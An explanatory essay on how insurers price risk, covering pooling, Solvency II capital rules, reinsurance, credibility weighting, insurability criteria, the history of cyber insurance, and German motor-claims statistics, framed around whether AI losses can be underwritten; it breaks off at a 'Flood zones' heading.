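# Insurance as a way of calculating risk, and whether insurers can underwrite advanced AI

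## How does an insurer turn an uncertain loss into a price?

Insurance is a contract in which the policyholder pays a fixed sum in advance, called the premium, and the insurer promises to pay for a specified kind of loss if it happens. The policyholder exchanges a large uncertain cost for a small certain one. The insurer can usually keep its promises because it makes the same exchange with thousands of policyholders at once. The practice is old. *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability* (Berliner, 1984) cites a Talmudic passage about donkey drivers who insured one another when travelling by caravan.

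Insurers cover fires, shipwrecks, surgical errors and stolen data. Some also cover losses caused by AI systems, while others have added policy clauses that exclude them. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) maps this split. Whether insurers cover or exclude an AI loss depends a good deal on how well it fits a calculation they developed for much older risks.

### Frequency, severity and expected loss

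An insurer first estimates how often a loss happens (its frequency, usually per policy per year) and how much it costs on average when it does (its severity). Multiplying the two gives the expected loss. If one in a hundred insured warehouses burns down each year, and a fire costs €1 million, the expected loss is 1% × €1 million = €10,000 per warehouse per year.

The €10,000 is what a policy costs the insurer on average, over many policies and many years. Of a hundred warehouse owners, ninety-nine lose nothing and one loses €1 million.

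Insurers estimate frequency and severity separately because different things affect them. Better wiring prevents fires, while sprinklers mostly reduce the cost of each fire. A rise in building costs changes severity but not frequency. Two risks with the same expected loss can behave very differently. A 0.1% annual chance of losing €10 million also has an expected loss of €10,000 a year, but an insurer should not charge the same for both.

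### Why a large pool is predictable

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a €1 million loss. Suppose also that the losses are independent, so a fire in one warehouse makes a fire in another neither more nor less likely. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, totalling €100 million, but in a given year there might be 93 claims, or 108. The insurer therefore needs to know how far the total tends to stray from the average, which is usually measured by the standard deviation.

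For one policy the standard deviation is €1 million × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about €99,500, which is ten times the expected loss. For independent policies it is the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) that add up, so the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of policies. Write *n* for the number of policies, *p* for the chance of a loss and *L* for its size:

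standard deviation of the total = *L* × √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*))

With the numbers above, that is €1 million × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ €9.95 million. The pool has 10,000 times the expected loss of a single policy but only 100 times the fluctuation, so the fluctuation falls from about 1,000% of the expected loss to about 10%. This illustrates the law of large numbers, which *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets* (Biener and Eling, 2012), a study of insurance for low-income households, calls the most important principle in insurance economics.

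In a pool of this size, yearly totals closely follow the bell curve, so the insurer can also calculate how high losses could run in a very bad year. On a bell curve, 99.5% of outcomes lie below the average plus 2.576 standard deviations, which here is €100 million + 2.576 × €9.95 million, or about €126 million. The insurer should expect a worse year only once in 200 years.

An insurer takes on other people's uncertainty and becomes steadier by doing so. Berliner, who worked at the reinsurer Swiss Re, called this the insurance company's paradox and explained why it is only an apparent one. Adding policies steadies the insurer as long as it lowers the standard deviation relative to premium income, even if the new policies differ from the old ones or are not fully independent of them. The example, however, depends entirely on independence, and its calculation would fail if a single cause struck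 thousands of policies together.

### From expected loss to premium

A premium of €10,000 would cover only the average bill. In roughly half of all years, claims would exceed premiums, and the insurer would have to pay the difference from its own money, called its capital. To cover claims in all but the worst year in 200, the insurer in the example needs about €25.6 million in capital, the difference between total claims in a 1-in-200 year and the expected total.

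The capital belongs to investors, who could put it elsewhere and want a return for exposing it to fires. Suppose they want 8% a year on top of what the money earns in safe investments. That is €2.05 million, or €205 for each of the 10,000 policies. Add the cost of selling policies, running the office and settling claims. If these expenses absorb a quarter of the premium (an assumed figure, as is the 8%), the price of the policy is (€10,000 + €205) ÷ 0.75, or about €13,600. In general form:

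premium = expected loss + charge for capital + charge for uncertainty + expenses

In this pool the capital charge is small, about 2% of the expected loss. It is small because the pool is large, as the same calculation for other pool sizes makes plain:

| Number of policies | Expected total | Standard deviation | 1-in-200 total | Capital charge per policy at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10,000 | €99,500 | €1 million | €79,200 |
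| 100 | €1 million | €1 million | €4 million | €2,400 |
| 10,000 | €100 million | €9.95 million | €126 million | €205 |
| 1,000,000 | €10 billion | €99.5 million | €10.26 billion | €21 |

An insurer that covered only one warehouse would have to charge almost €90,000 before expenses for a risk with an expected loss of €10,000 a year, and hardly anyone would pay that much.

Rare, large losses also cost more to insure than common, small ones with the same expected total. If each of the 10,000 policies instead had a 0.1% chance of a €10 million loss, the expected total would still be €100 million, but it would come from ten claims rather than a hundred. A 1-in-200 year would bring 19 claims, so the insurer would need €90 million of capital, and the charge per policy would rise from €205 to €720.

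The charge for uncertainty covers two kinds of risk. Biener and Eling distinguish process risk, the ordinary fluctuation of claims around their average, from parameter risk, the possibility that the insurer has the average wrong. Pooling reduces process risk but not parameter risk, because a mistaken estimate applies to every policy in the pool. Suppose the insurer thinks the true frequency is equally likely to be 0.8% or 1.2%. Its best guess is still 1%, and the expected loss is still €10,000, but the 1-in-200 total rises from €126 million to about €145 million, and the capital charge from €205 to about €360. With a million policies the charge would still be about €180, compared with €21 if the insurer knew the frequency, and no pool, however large, would bring it below €160. The charge for parameter risk is larger when an insurer has few past claims from which to estimate the average.

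### How much capital the law demands

The 1-in-200 year in the example is the legal standard in the European Union. *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), known to insurers as Solvency II, requires them to hold enough capital to have at least a 99.5% probability of meeting their obligations over the next twelve months, which means ruin in no more than 1 in 200 cases.

The binding rule is in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, an article of an EU directive that EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, reproduces in its rulebook. It sets the requirement equal to the "Value-at-Risk" of the insurer's basic own funds at a confidence level of 99.5% over one year. Own funds are roughly the insurer's assets minus what it owes. Value-at-Risk is the fall in those funds that only the worst 0.5% of years would exceed. Besides claims, the insurer must count losses on its investments, the failure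 of companies that owe it money, and its own operational failures, including legal risks. It may calculate the requirement with a standard formula, which assesses each category of risk and then aggregates them, or with an internal model that the supervisor has approved beforehand. An insurer that falls below a lower threshold, the Minimum Capital Requirement, and cannot recover quickly loses its licence.

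Value-at-Risk marks where the worst 0.5% of years begins but does not measure how bad those years are, which matters for very large risks. On its own, a policy that pays out €50 million once in 500 years adds nothing to the capital requirement, because the payout falls within that worst 0.5%.

Solvency II also contains something close to the premium formula. Under its article on the *Calculation of technical provisions*, insurers must value the claims they expect to pay as a best estimate plus a risk margin. The best estimate, which corresponds to the expected loss, is the probability-weighted average of future cash flows, adjusted for the time value of money. EIOPA's rulebook defines the risk margin, which corresponds to the capital charge, as the cost of providing the required capital for as long as the obligations last.

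The Actuarial Association of Europe (2025) reports that the official price of capital will fall from 6% to 4.75%, which by itself cuts the risk margin by about 21%. Callaghan, McCaw and Modasia (2026), consultants at the actuarial firm Milliman, say the revised rules take effect on 30 January 2027. In the warehouse example, €205 at 8% would be €154 at 6% and €122 at 4.75%. The official rate governs how insurers value their obligations, but investors can still ask for a higher return.

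### Deductibles, limits, layers and reinsurance

Few policies promise to pay every loss in full. The policyholder pays the first part of each loss, called the deductible, which spares the insurer small claims that can cost more to process than they are worth. The insurer pays the rest up to a limit, so that it knows the most it could have to pay.

When a company needs more cover than one insurer will sell, it buys the cover in layers from several. Say a manufacturer wants €100 million of liability insurance, which pays the damages it owes to other people. It keeps a deductible of €1 million. One insurer covers the next €10 million, a second covers the €40 million above that, and a third covers the top €50 million. If a court orders the manufacturer to pay €30 million, the manufacturer pays €1 million, the first insurer pays €10 million, the second pays €19 million and the third pays nothing.

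The top layer is hard to price because it may pay nothing for decades. The bottom layer produces regular claims, so its price is mostly expected loss, and past claims are a decent guide. The top layer may have no past claims, and its price consists largely of the charges for capital and uncertainty.

Insurers buy their own insurance from reinsurers. In a proportional contract, the reinsurer takes a fixed share of every premium and every claim. In an excess-of-loss contract, it pays only the part of a claim, or of all claims from one event, above an agreed amount. A stop-loss contract works the same way but covers the insurer's total claims for a year.

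Suppose the warehouse insurer buys a stop-loss contract for the part of its yearly bill between €110 million and €130 million. The contract would pay in roughly one year in seven, with an expected payout of about €0.9 million a year. The insurer's bill in a 1-in-200 year would drop from €126 million to €110 million, so it would need about €11 million of capital instead of €25.6 million. At 8%, this saves almost €1.2 million a year, so the insurer gains from any reinsurance premium under about €2 million. The reinsurer has to recover the €0.9 million plus its own capital charge, which can be modest if it also insures against risks such as earthquakes in Japan and hail in Bavaria, so a premium between its costs and €2 million can benefit both. Solvency II allows the lower capital only if the insurer also accounts for the chance that the reinsurer fails to pay.

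Berliner thought insurers could not keep passing risk on until nobody felt it, either in theory or in practice. Only so many companies can carry a risk, and at some point the cost of another transfer exceeds the benefit. But reinsurance does let small insurers compete with large ones for large risks.

### How past claims change the price

In practice, the 1% assumed so far is an estimate that insurers revise as claims come in. It is hard to know how much weight to give those claims. If a customer with 100 insured warehouses has three fires in a year, its true frequency could be 3%, or it could be an average customer that had bad luck.

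Actuaries answer with credibility weighting. The new estimate is a blend of the customer's own record and the average of similar customers:

new estimate = *Z* × own record + (1 − *Z*) × class average, with *Z* = *n* ÷ (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the amount of experience in warehouse-years. The constant *k* compares the variation due to luck in any one customer's results with the real differences between customers. The more customers differ, the smaller *k* is and the more an unusual record counts.

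Suppose true frequencies scatter around 1% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Then *k* is about 400. For the customer with 100 warehouses, *Z* = 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2, and the new estimate is 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.4%. Its expected loss per warehouse rises from €10,000 to €14,000, well below the €30,000 it would be based on its own record alone. If the customer had 4,000 warehouse-years of data, *Z* would be about 0.91, and the insurer would rely almost entirely on that customer's record. For the owner of a single warehouse, *Z* after one year is 0.0025, so even a fire raises the estimate only from 1% to about 1.25%.

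A newcomer with no record simply pays the class average. The method has nothing to offer when the class has no record either.

### Moral hazard and adverse selection

A fire has no idea whether the building is insured, but the owner does. This creates two problems that no amount of pooling removes.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once somebody else bears the loss. If insured owners skip inspections and the frequency of fires rises from 1% to 1.2%, the insurer's expected bill rises to €120 million. An average year then uses up most of the €25.6 million meant for a terrible one. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that the size of the problem depends mainly on the policy limit, because more cover leaves more room for carelessness. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, but on this point the article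 follows the standard economics. It also lists the usual remedies. Insurers leave part of the loss with the customer through deductibles and copayments, charge each customer according to its own risk, monitor behaviour, make cover conditional on safety practices, and refuse claims from policyholders who broke the terms.

The most familiar remedy, a deductible with full cover above it, is not always the best one. A deductible of €1 million gives a firm very little reason to care whether an accident costs €50 million or €500 million. Zeckhauser (1996), in *Insurance and Catastrophes*, argues that when policyholders' efforts do most to prevent the largest losses, or to keep them from growing, the policyholders should bear some of the risk even when losses are high. This would hold even if the insurer had infinite resources and no aversion to risk.

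Adverse selection, which happens before anyone signs, is the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most cover when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. Say half of the 10,000 owners have a true fire risk of 0.5% and the other half 1.5%. The average is 1%, so a price based on an expected loss of €10,000 each looks right. But the careful owners have an expected loss of only €5,000, and some will decide that the policy is a bad bargain. If all of them leave, the insurer collects €50 million towards expected losses from the remaining 5,000 policies and should expect €75 million in claims. It then has to raise the price, which drives off the least risky of those who stayed. Insurers use questionnaires, inspections and a choice of deductibles largely to stop this spiral. The deductibles help because people who know they are careful are more willing to accept a high one.

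### Berliner's criteria of insurability

The most widely used criteria for whether an insurer can cover a risk come from Berliner's 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks*. The first five are actuarial, the next two concern the market and the last two concern society. Most of the examples below come from Biener and Eling and from two publications by the Geneva Association, an insurers' think tank. Geneva Association (2020) covers pandemics, and Geneva Association (2023) rates several emerging risks against Berliner's criteria.

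| Criterion | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Losses are accidental, independent and predictable | Fails for COVID-19 lockdowns: governments closed whole economies deliberately and at once |
| Maximum possible loss | The worst event would not ruin the insurer | Fails for war, which has no identifiable maximum and which most policies exclude |
| Average loss per event | Moderate | Largely met by everyday data breaches and ransomware |
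| Loss exposure | Enough separate risks to estimate and spread losses | Weak in African burial societies, many of them small, when HIV deaths rose |
| Information asymmetry | Moral hazard and adverse selection stay within bounds | Difficult for loss of reputation: a firm knows its own secrets best |
| Premium | Covers the insurer's costs, and buyers can afford it | Difficult for drought and storm cover in poor countries, where thin data push prices up |
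| Cover limits | High enough to make the policy worth buying | Doubtful in some health insurance for the poor, with very low limits |
| Public policy | Cover fits society's values and does not encourage crime | Fails for a policy that would pay arsonists for their own buildings |
| Legal restrictions | The law permits the cover and is reasonably stable | Strained in the U.S. liability crisis of the 1980s, when some insurers stopped covering liability |

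The number of criteria varies a little between authors. Leung and colleagues count eight, because they leave out legal restrictions, and then compress those into six. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) keeps all nine. Authors also disagree about the fourth criterion. Berliner originally required losses to be frequent, but Biener and Eling replaced this with a large pool, partly because, they argue, handling claims for very frequent losses costs more than the cover is worth.

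How strictly to apply the list is less settled. The Geneva Association's pandemic study states that a risk is uninsurable for a professional insurer if it fails even one criterion. But it also quotes Berliner's view that limits to insurability can only be analysed, not defined, and accepts that a risk is insurable whenever a buyer and an insurer agree on terms. Jia and colleagues call the evaluation "inherently subjective". The looser reading seems closer to how the market behaves, since most of the criteria are matters of degree and insurers can often make up for a poor score by raising the price or lowering the coverage limit. Some of the nine criteria also cause more trouble in practice than others. Biener and Eling reviewed 131 studies of insurance for the poor, of which 41% raised information asymmetry, 38% raised the premium, and none discussed the average loss per event.

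The pandemic study also offers a reason to ask whether a particular kind of loss is insurable, rather than whether an event is. Insurers had an interest in arguing in 2020 that they could not insure lockdown losses, but the argument holds up because the closures hit nearly every business at once and their cost depended on decisions by officials that no model could predict. Life insurers, however, generally did not exclude pandemics from their policies, because they could model excess deaths using epidemiologists' long records. Many also sell annuities, which pay out for as long as the customer lives, so higher mortality raises their costs on life insurance and lowers them on annuities.

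## Can insurers price a risk that has no loss record?

Credibility weighting needs a class average. If nobody has yet claimed for a type of loss, there is no average, and the underwriter (the person at an insurer who decides which risks to accept, and at what price) has to use something else, usually judgement. Underwriters have long done this, but economists and sociologists disagree about whether the result is still insurance or closer to a bet, and about how far the practice can be extended.

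### Knight on risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) sorted probabilities by how people arrive at them. People can work out the chance of rolling a six from the shape of the die, but they can learn the chance of a warehouse fire only by counting past fires. Neither method works for a manufacturer deciding whether to expand a factory. The circumstances are so particular that records of other expansions would be little help, and the manufacturer has to rely on an estimate. Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot.

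Knight thought insurers could sometimes cover uncertainty as well as risk. In the same book, Knight describes underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, who insured businesses against the cancellation of a royal coronation, or guaranteed the weather in places that had no weather records. Knight calls this "almost pure guesswork", but adds that the premiums cover the losses if the estimates are competent and conservative. Even fire insurers, who by then sorted buildings into thousands of classes, relied heavily on judgement.

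Pricing by guesswork can be profitable because errors about unrelated events tend to cancel out. Suppose an underwriter insures 400 one-off events for €1 million each and estimates a 5% chance of a claim on each. In fact, each event's true chance is equally likely to be 2.5% or 7.5%, independently of the others, and the underwriter cannot tell which. The expected number of claims is still 20, with a standard deviation of 4.4, exactly as if 5% had been right for every event.

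Now suppose that the underwriter makes the same mistake in all 400 estimates, so that the true chance of each event is either 2.5% for all of them or 7.5% for all of them. The underwriter should still expect 20 claims on average, but the standard deviation rises to 10.9. This added uncertainty is called parameter risk, and a larger pool does not remove it. An underwriter who sells 400 policies on the same new technology probably makes the same mistake in all of them, while one who insures coronations, cricket matches and racehorses makes mostly separate mistakes.

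Since uniqueness alone does not prevent a risk from being insured, Knight argued that so many business risks remain uninsured largely because of moral hazard. Whether a factory extension succeeds, for example, depends on the manufacturer's own decisions, which an insurer can neither classify nor control. Knight also thought that an insurer must both stay solvent and persuade each customer that the premium roughly matches that customer's own chance of loss, which is hard when the premium is based on guesswork.

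### Ewald and Beck on the limits of calculation

François Ewald, a French theorist of insurance, gave insurers a more active role. In "Insurance and Risk", an essay in *The Foucault Effect* (edited by Burchell, Gordon and Miller, 1991), he writes, "Nothing is a risk in itself; there is no risk in reality." In his account, risk is a way of treating events. After a mining accident, a judge asks whose fault it was, while an insurer counts accidents across many miners. Nineteenth-century insurers found that the accident rate barely changed from year to year, regardless of who was careless. By counting accidents together, they turned private misfortunes into a risk they could price.

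For Ewald, a risk in the insurer's sense is calculable, belongs to a population and concerns a sum of money. Insuring a sum of money helps when nobody knows how bad a loss could be. No insurer can work out what a hand is worth to the person who loses it, so the contract fixes the payment in advance. A policy limit similarly caps what the insurer will pay for losses from a new technology.

Ewald also observed that insurers kept finding ways to cover what had once seemed uninsurable, especially through reinsurance. But he considered calculability essential, because without a probability that somebody can evaluate, insurance would be no different from a wager. By that standard, the coronation policies were wagers. Knight's looser account better fits what Lloyd's underwriters did, though Ewald's explains why a statistician might not want to underwrite such policies.

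In *Living in the world risk society*, the German sociologist Ulrich Beck (2006) argues that modern societies have begun to produce global risks whose causes and effects have no fixed location, whose consequences nobody can calculate, and which no payment could compensate for. One of his examples is the coolant gases called CFCs. About 45 years passed between their discovery and 1974, when the chemists Rowland and Molina proposed that they destroy the ozone layer. During that time, an insurer of refrigerator makers could not have charged for the danger because nobody suspected it.

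In a later article, *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, Beck calls the new threats "no longer insurable in their ultimate effects". Sørensen (2018), in *Ulrich Beck*, places such non-calculable, and therefore uninsurable, risks at the centre of Beck's theory. As a practical test, Beck proposed that calculable risk ends where private insurers refuse to sell cover. The test has some appeal because engineers and ministers may have reasons to call a technology safe, whereas an insurer that agrees has to risk its own money.

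But an insurer may understand a risk well and still refuse it because it lacks the capital, fears moral hazard, or finds that customers will not pay the price. Insurers also sometimes accept risks that they have not calculated. *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance*, a paper from the Wharton School, recounts how American insurers covered terrorism within general property policies for seven decades and began to exclude it after the attacks of September 11, 2001. By Beck's test, terrorism would have become incalculable soon after the attacks, although insurers had not been calculating it before.

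### Cover without calculation

Sociologists who studied insurers more closely found this pattern elsewhere. In *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, Ericson and Doyle (2004) report findings that challenge many of Beck's claims about catastrophes and insurability. The insurers they describe make decisions under uncertainty that could bring windfall profits or ruinous losses. According to Ericson and Doyle, these decisions also create crises in which cover disappears, as well as new forms of inequality and exclusion. A company that depends on insurance can therefore face uncertainty about both the disaster and whether its insurer will renew the policy.

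Insurers have also found substitutes for a loss record. In one of them, experts simulate disasters instead of counting past ones. Collier (2008) calls this "enactment" and, in *Enacting catastrophe*, traces it from American planning for nuclear attack in the late 1940s, through models of natural hazards in the 1960s and 1970s, to assessments of terrorism. For example, a hurricane model generates thousands of plausible storms, runs each across a map of insured buildings, estimates the damage and adds up what the policies would pay. From the results, the insurer can estimate how often to expect losses larger than any it has seen.

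The method works best where scientists understand the hazard. Modelers can use physics and weather records to estimate how often severe hurricanes form. They have nothing comparable for terrorism, so although they can estimate the damage from an explosion quite well, they rely on expert opinion to estimate how often attacks will occur. Bougen (2003), in *Catastrophe risk*, adds that new ways of financing catastrophes emerged where fears of non-insurability met the "extremes of capitalist ingenuity". These provide more money for claims, but insurers still lack the data to estimate the frequency of attacks.

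The critics have good evidence against Beck's test, since insurers do sell cover for risks they cannot calculate, but weaker evidence against the claim about "ultimate effects". An insurer that covers a chemical plant up to €500 million has not insured the ruin of a river system, and Beck was mostly concerned with the damage above the limit. Insurers can price the damage below the limit surprisingly well. Trout cites a 1981 study which inferred from nuclear insurers' premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years. Later experience supported that estimate over an official one of once in 20,000.

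### What insurers charge for not knowing

Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and colleagues asked underwriters and actuaries to price hypothetical risks, and found that they quoted higher premiums when the probability was ambiguous, even if the best estimate was the same. In later experiments, insurers charged extra both when experts agreed on a range of probabilities and when each expert gave a precise figure but the figures conflicted.

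It is less clear whether they were irrational. Parameter risk justifies some surcharge, but in the warehouse example it added only about €155 to an expected loss of €10,000.

Competition gives insurers a better reason to add a margin. Suppose five insurers bid for a policy with a true expected loss of €10,000, and each insurer's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between €5,000 and €15,000. If each quotes its estimate, the customer picks the lowest, which averages about €6,700. The winning insurer therefore underestimates the risk by a third on average, a problem economists call the winner's curse. To break even on claims, all five would have to raise their estimates by half before quoting. If they had a firm probability, they would all arrive at €10,000 and wouldn't need this margin. An underwriter who adds 50% for ambiguity may have learned this from experience.

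### How cyber insurers learned to price

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacked or failing computer systems, is the closest historical test. Its first underwriters had few claims to study, and part of the risk came from criminals who adapted to each new defence. Underwriters asked applicants to fill in questionnaires on topics such as backups and passwords, and adjusted the price based on the answers.

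Cyber insurers could have learned faster if they had shared their claims data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that they kept it to themselves because each hoped to profit from knowing more than its rivals. Major insurers did not form CyberAcuView, a partnership to pool the data, until 2021. The paper's authors include employees of insurers, a broker and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and they want insurers to cooperate on AI cover, so they have a reason to stress the harm done by not cooperating. But the case for pooling also follows from ordinary statistics, because estimates based on more claims are generally more reliable.

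Even one insurer can replace a guess with data fairly quickly. It can use the credibility formula, with the underwriter's guess in place of the missing class average. Suppose the underwriter guesses that 1% of customers will claim in a year, and gives that guess the same weight as 100 policy-years of experience. The insurer then sells 2,000 policies and receives 30 claims in the first year, a rate of 1.5%. Its new estimate is (2,000 ÷ 2,100) × 1.5% + (100 ÷ 2,100) × 1%, or about 1.48%, so the original guess hardly matters after one year.

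The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same. Suppose instead that claims run at exactly 1% for three years, and then criminals find a better method that triples the rate to 3%. An insurer that weighs all its experience equally now has 121 claims over 8,100 policy-years, including the 100 for the guess, so it estimates a rate of about 1.5%, half the new rate. An insurer with no record from before the change would have come closer, so when a risk changes quickly, an old loss record can make the estimate worse.

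Insurers protect themselves against such errors by charging more than they expect to pay in claims and expenses. Trout puts the usual target for the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums, between 40% and 60%. At a target of 50%, with expenses taking a quarter of the premium as in the warehouse example, claims can exceed the estimate by half before the insurer loses money on its underwriting. Most policies also last only a year, so the insurer can correct the price at renewal.

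### NotPetya and silent cyber

In 2017 two outbreaks of malicious software tested these prices. WannaCry locked computers around the world in May and caused about $60 million in insured losses. NotPetya, which spread in June from Ukrainian accounting software to companies in many countries, caused about $3 billion. Yet Trout reports that cyber insurance had a loss ratio of only 32.4% that year, lower than in previous years, and that premiums remained stable until 2019. Trout concludes that insurers had priced in events of this size.

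The conclusion is too generous, because much of the NotPetya loss did not fall on cyber policies. The drug maker Merck sought about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers argued that the policies excluded the attack as an act of war, but courts in New Jersey disagreed, and the parties settled in January 2024. The size of the cyber insurance market also suggests that other policies bore much of the loss. Trout and colleagues put worldwide cyber premiums at about $16 billion in recent years, and the market was much smaller in 2017. A $3 billion loss is nearly a fifth of $16 billion, so it would have noticeably raised cyber insurers' loss ratio if they had paid all of it.

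Insurers use the term "silent cyber" for this kind of exposure, in which a property or liability policy that does not mention computer attacks may turn out to cover them. A property underwriter who had asked about sprinklers and wiring, but not about software updates, had in effect charged nothing to cover NotPetya. In 2019 Lloyd's responded by requiring policies to state clearly whether they cover cyber losses. It phased in the rule from January 2020, starting with property insurance. The rule forced underwriters to decide whether they were selling cover for malware, and those who were could then charge for it, even though malware was no more predictable than before.

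Trout concludes from cyber, pandemic, nuclear and terrorism insurance that insurers cope reasonably well with risks they recognise but cannot quantify, and fail badly with risks they never considered. Four cases are not many, but NotPetya supports this pattern more strongly than Trout suggests. Cyber underwriters, who knew they were insuring against malware, had a good year, while some property insurers faced enormous claims.

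### Ransomware and the repricing of 2020 and 2021

The next shock, ransomware, did reach cyber policies. This software locks a victim's files until somebody pays, and it drove up claims in 2020 and 2021. Loss ratios jumped, and insurers quickly raised premiums.

Trout blames the pandemic for the surge. Staff moved to remote work before IT departments had secured it, and criminals exploited fear and confusion. Loss ratios and premiums later returned to their earlier levels. On this view, insurers understood cyber risk but failed to foresee a pandemic. A year later, Trout and colleagues put more weight on lax underwriting. Insurers competing for customers had not insisted on basic precautions such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Requiring these precautions earlier might have reduced the surge.

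The recovery fits both explanations, because the pandemic receded during the same years in which insurers agreed on minimum security requirements. Customers saw prices rise abruptly, much as Ericson and Doyle would have predicted. Annual contracts let an insurer survive a bad estimate by raising prices at renewal.

### The cyber catastrophe that has not happened

Forecasters have described far larger events than NotPetya. Among the estimates Trout collects, a 2019 study of selected scenarios put insured losses in the United States at $23.8 billion, and a 2023 model put the 1-in-250-year loss there at $30 billion. The worst recent incident, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike in 2024, cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion.

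The absence of a $30 billion loss is weak evidence about how often to expect one. If such a loss occurs on average once in 250 years, the chance of having none in twenty years is 0.996²⁰, or about 92%. If it occurs once in 50 years, the chance is still 67%. Twenty years without a loss would barely help an insurer choose between the two estimates, although one implies five times as many losses as the other.

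The price of covering such a loss can depend less on its frequency than on the cost of the capital held to pay for it. If insurers hold the full $30 billion in capital, at the 8% a year assumed for the warehouses, the capital costs $2.4 billion a year. Expected claims add $120 million a year at a frequency of 1 in 250 and $600 million at 1 in 50, so a fivefold error in the frequency changes the total cost by about a fifth. Reinsurers that spread the same capital over many unrelated disasters can charge less, but the frequency then makes up more of their price. Both insurers and reinsurers need to know how large the loss can get.

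Cyber insurers deal with that question mainly through contract terms that limit what they pay. Trout attributes their profits partly to accurate pricing and partly to exclusions and sublimits, which are lower caps on particular kinds of loss. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers also pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers, and that an insured business's policy covers only 28% of the losses in an average breach. Across the economy, insurance covers somewhere between 1% and 10% of cyber losses.

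## How do the German and European federations help make risks calculable?

German motor insurers send their claims data to a trade federation, whereas cyber insurers kept their early claims data from one another. The federation gives the motor insurers averages more precise than any of them could calculate alone. It also maps flood risk and drafts model policy terms, including a set for cyber insurance.

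### Federations and supervisors

The German federation is the Gesamtverband der Deutschen Versicherungswirtschaft, or GDV. According to its entry in the Bavarian state parliament's lobby register, it has about 460 members, all private insurers, with 454 million policies and €1.9 trillion in investments between them. The European federation, Insurance Europe, is made up of national associations like the GDV and represents them before EU institutions and international bodies. The GDV does the technical work described below.

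Neither federation is a public authority. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), an extract from the federal lobby register, lists the GDV as a registered association and trade body. Insurers are supervised by EIOPA at European level and in Germany by BaFin, which licenses them and can withdraw their licences. The GDV has neither power, and its members may ignore its statistics and model terms.

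The GDV provides technical services to its members and also lobbies for them. Its claims tables deserve more trust than its position papers, because members price policies with the tables and need them to be accurate, whereas the GDV writes the papers to persuade legislators.

### From members' claims to a motor premium

For each type of car, such as the VW Polo V 1.4, the GDV's members report how many they insured, how many claims these cars produced and what the claims cost. Few insurers cover enough cars of one type to measure its risk well. If a type causes about 100 liability claims a year across the market, an insurer with 3% of those cars would expect only three, and could easily see one or five.

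To make the figures more stable still, the GDV's statisticians combine technically similar cars into "construction groups". For each group, they calculate an index of expected claims cost per car relative to the average, which determines the type class of the cars in it. They use the last three years of claims, according to *Neue Typklassen für 27.000 Automodelle* (2016), a trade press report on one recalculation. That recalculation moved only 1% to 3% of vehicles by more than one class. The GDV's *Beispiele für Typklassen in der Kfz-Versicherung 2024* lists the Polo in class 15 for liability, on a scale from 10 to 25, with separate classes for damage to the car itself.

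The GDV treats places in much the same way. *Neue Regionalklassen* (2018) reports that the GDV calculates an index for each of about 400 registration districts, with 100 as the national average, and sorts these districts into 12 regional classes for liability insurance.

Each insurer then decides how to use the classes. Allianz's *Wie setzt sich mein Beitrag zusammen?*, a leaflet for customers, promises lower premiums for better classes. Other factors in the GDV's *Tarifmerkmale der Kfz-Versicherung* include annual mileage, the drivers' ages and the number of years without an accident. The GDV's own non-binding calculation multiplies such factors together:

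expected loss = average × type factor × region factor × mileage factor × accident-free factor

If we assume an average of €300 and factors of 0.90, 1.05, 0.95 and 0.80, the expected loss for one Polo driver is about €215 a year. If expenses and capital take a quarter of the premium, the insurer charges about €287. A rival whose own claims suggest that the Polo is no safer than average would use 1.00 instead of 0.90 and charge about €319. The GDV's figures help both insurers estimate the expected loss, but each sets its own price.

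### What it took to measure driver assistance

The same data produced something close to loss statistics on automated systems. In *Fahrerassistenzsysteme*, a study for the GDV, Schult and Schurath (2025) asked whether cars with driver assistance cause fewer claims. Members' claims records did not show which cars had it, so the GDV approached the manufacturers. After years of negotiation, some supplied that information in 2022 and 2023. Schult and Schurath matched it to claims from 2021 to 2023 using pseudonymised vehicle identification numbers. The match covered about 15% of the cars in the liability data, or 16.8 million vehicle-years.

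Newer cars have more of these systems, and their drivers may differ too. The authors therefore compared cars within the same construction group and adjusted for vehicle age and the usual tariff factors. Cars with automatic emergency braking had about 10% fewer liability claims. Adaptive cruise control, lane assistance and parking assistance were each associated with about 5% fewer. If these effects multiply, a car with all four should have 23% fewer claims than a car with none, and the measured difference was 26%. The authors acknowledge that part of this difference may still come from other systems in the car or from the kind of people who buy such cars.

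The average cost of a liability claim hardly changed. In comprehensive insurance, which also pays for damage to the policyholder's own car, the systems had little effect on total claims costs. They prevent only some of the covered losses, and their sensors make repairs more expensive.

An insurer would find it harder to build a similar table for a product such as customer service chatbots. Every car has an identification number that links a claim to the car's equipment, and insurers can easily count exposure in vehicle-years. Chatbots have no agreed equivalent of either. The car study was also published in May 2025 but covered accidents from 2021 to 2023, and a developer may replace an AI model several times in such a period.

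### Flood zones

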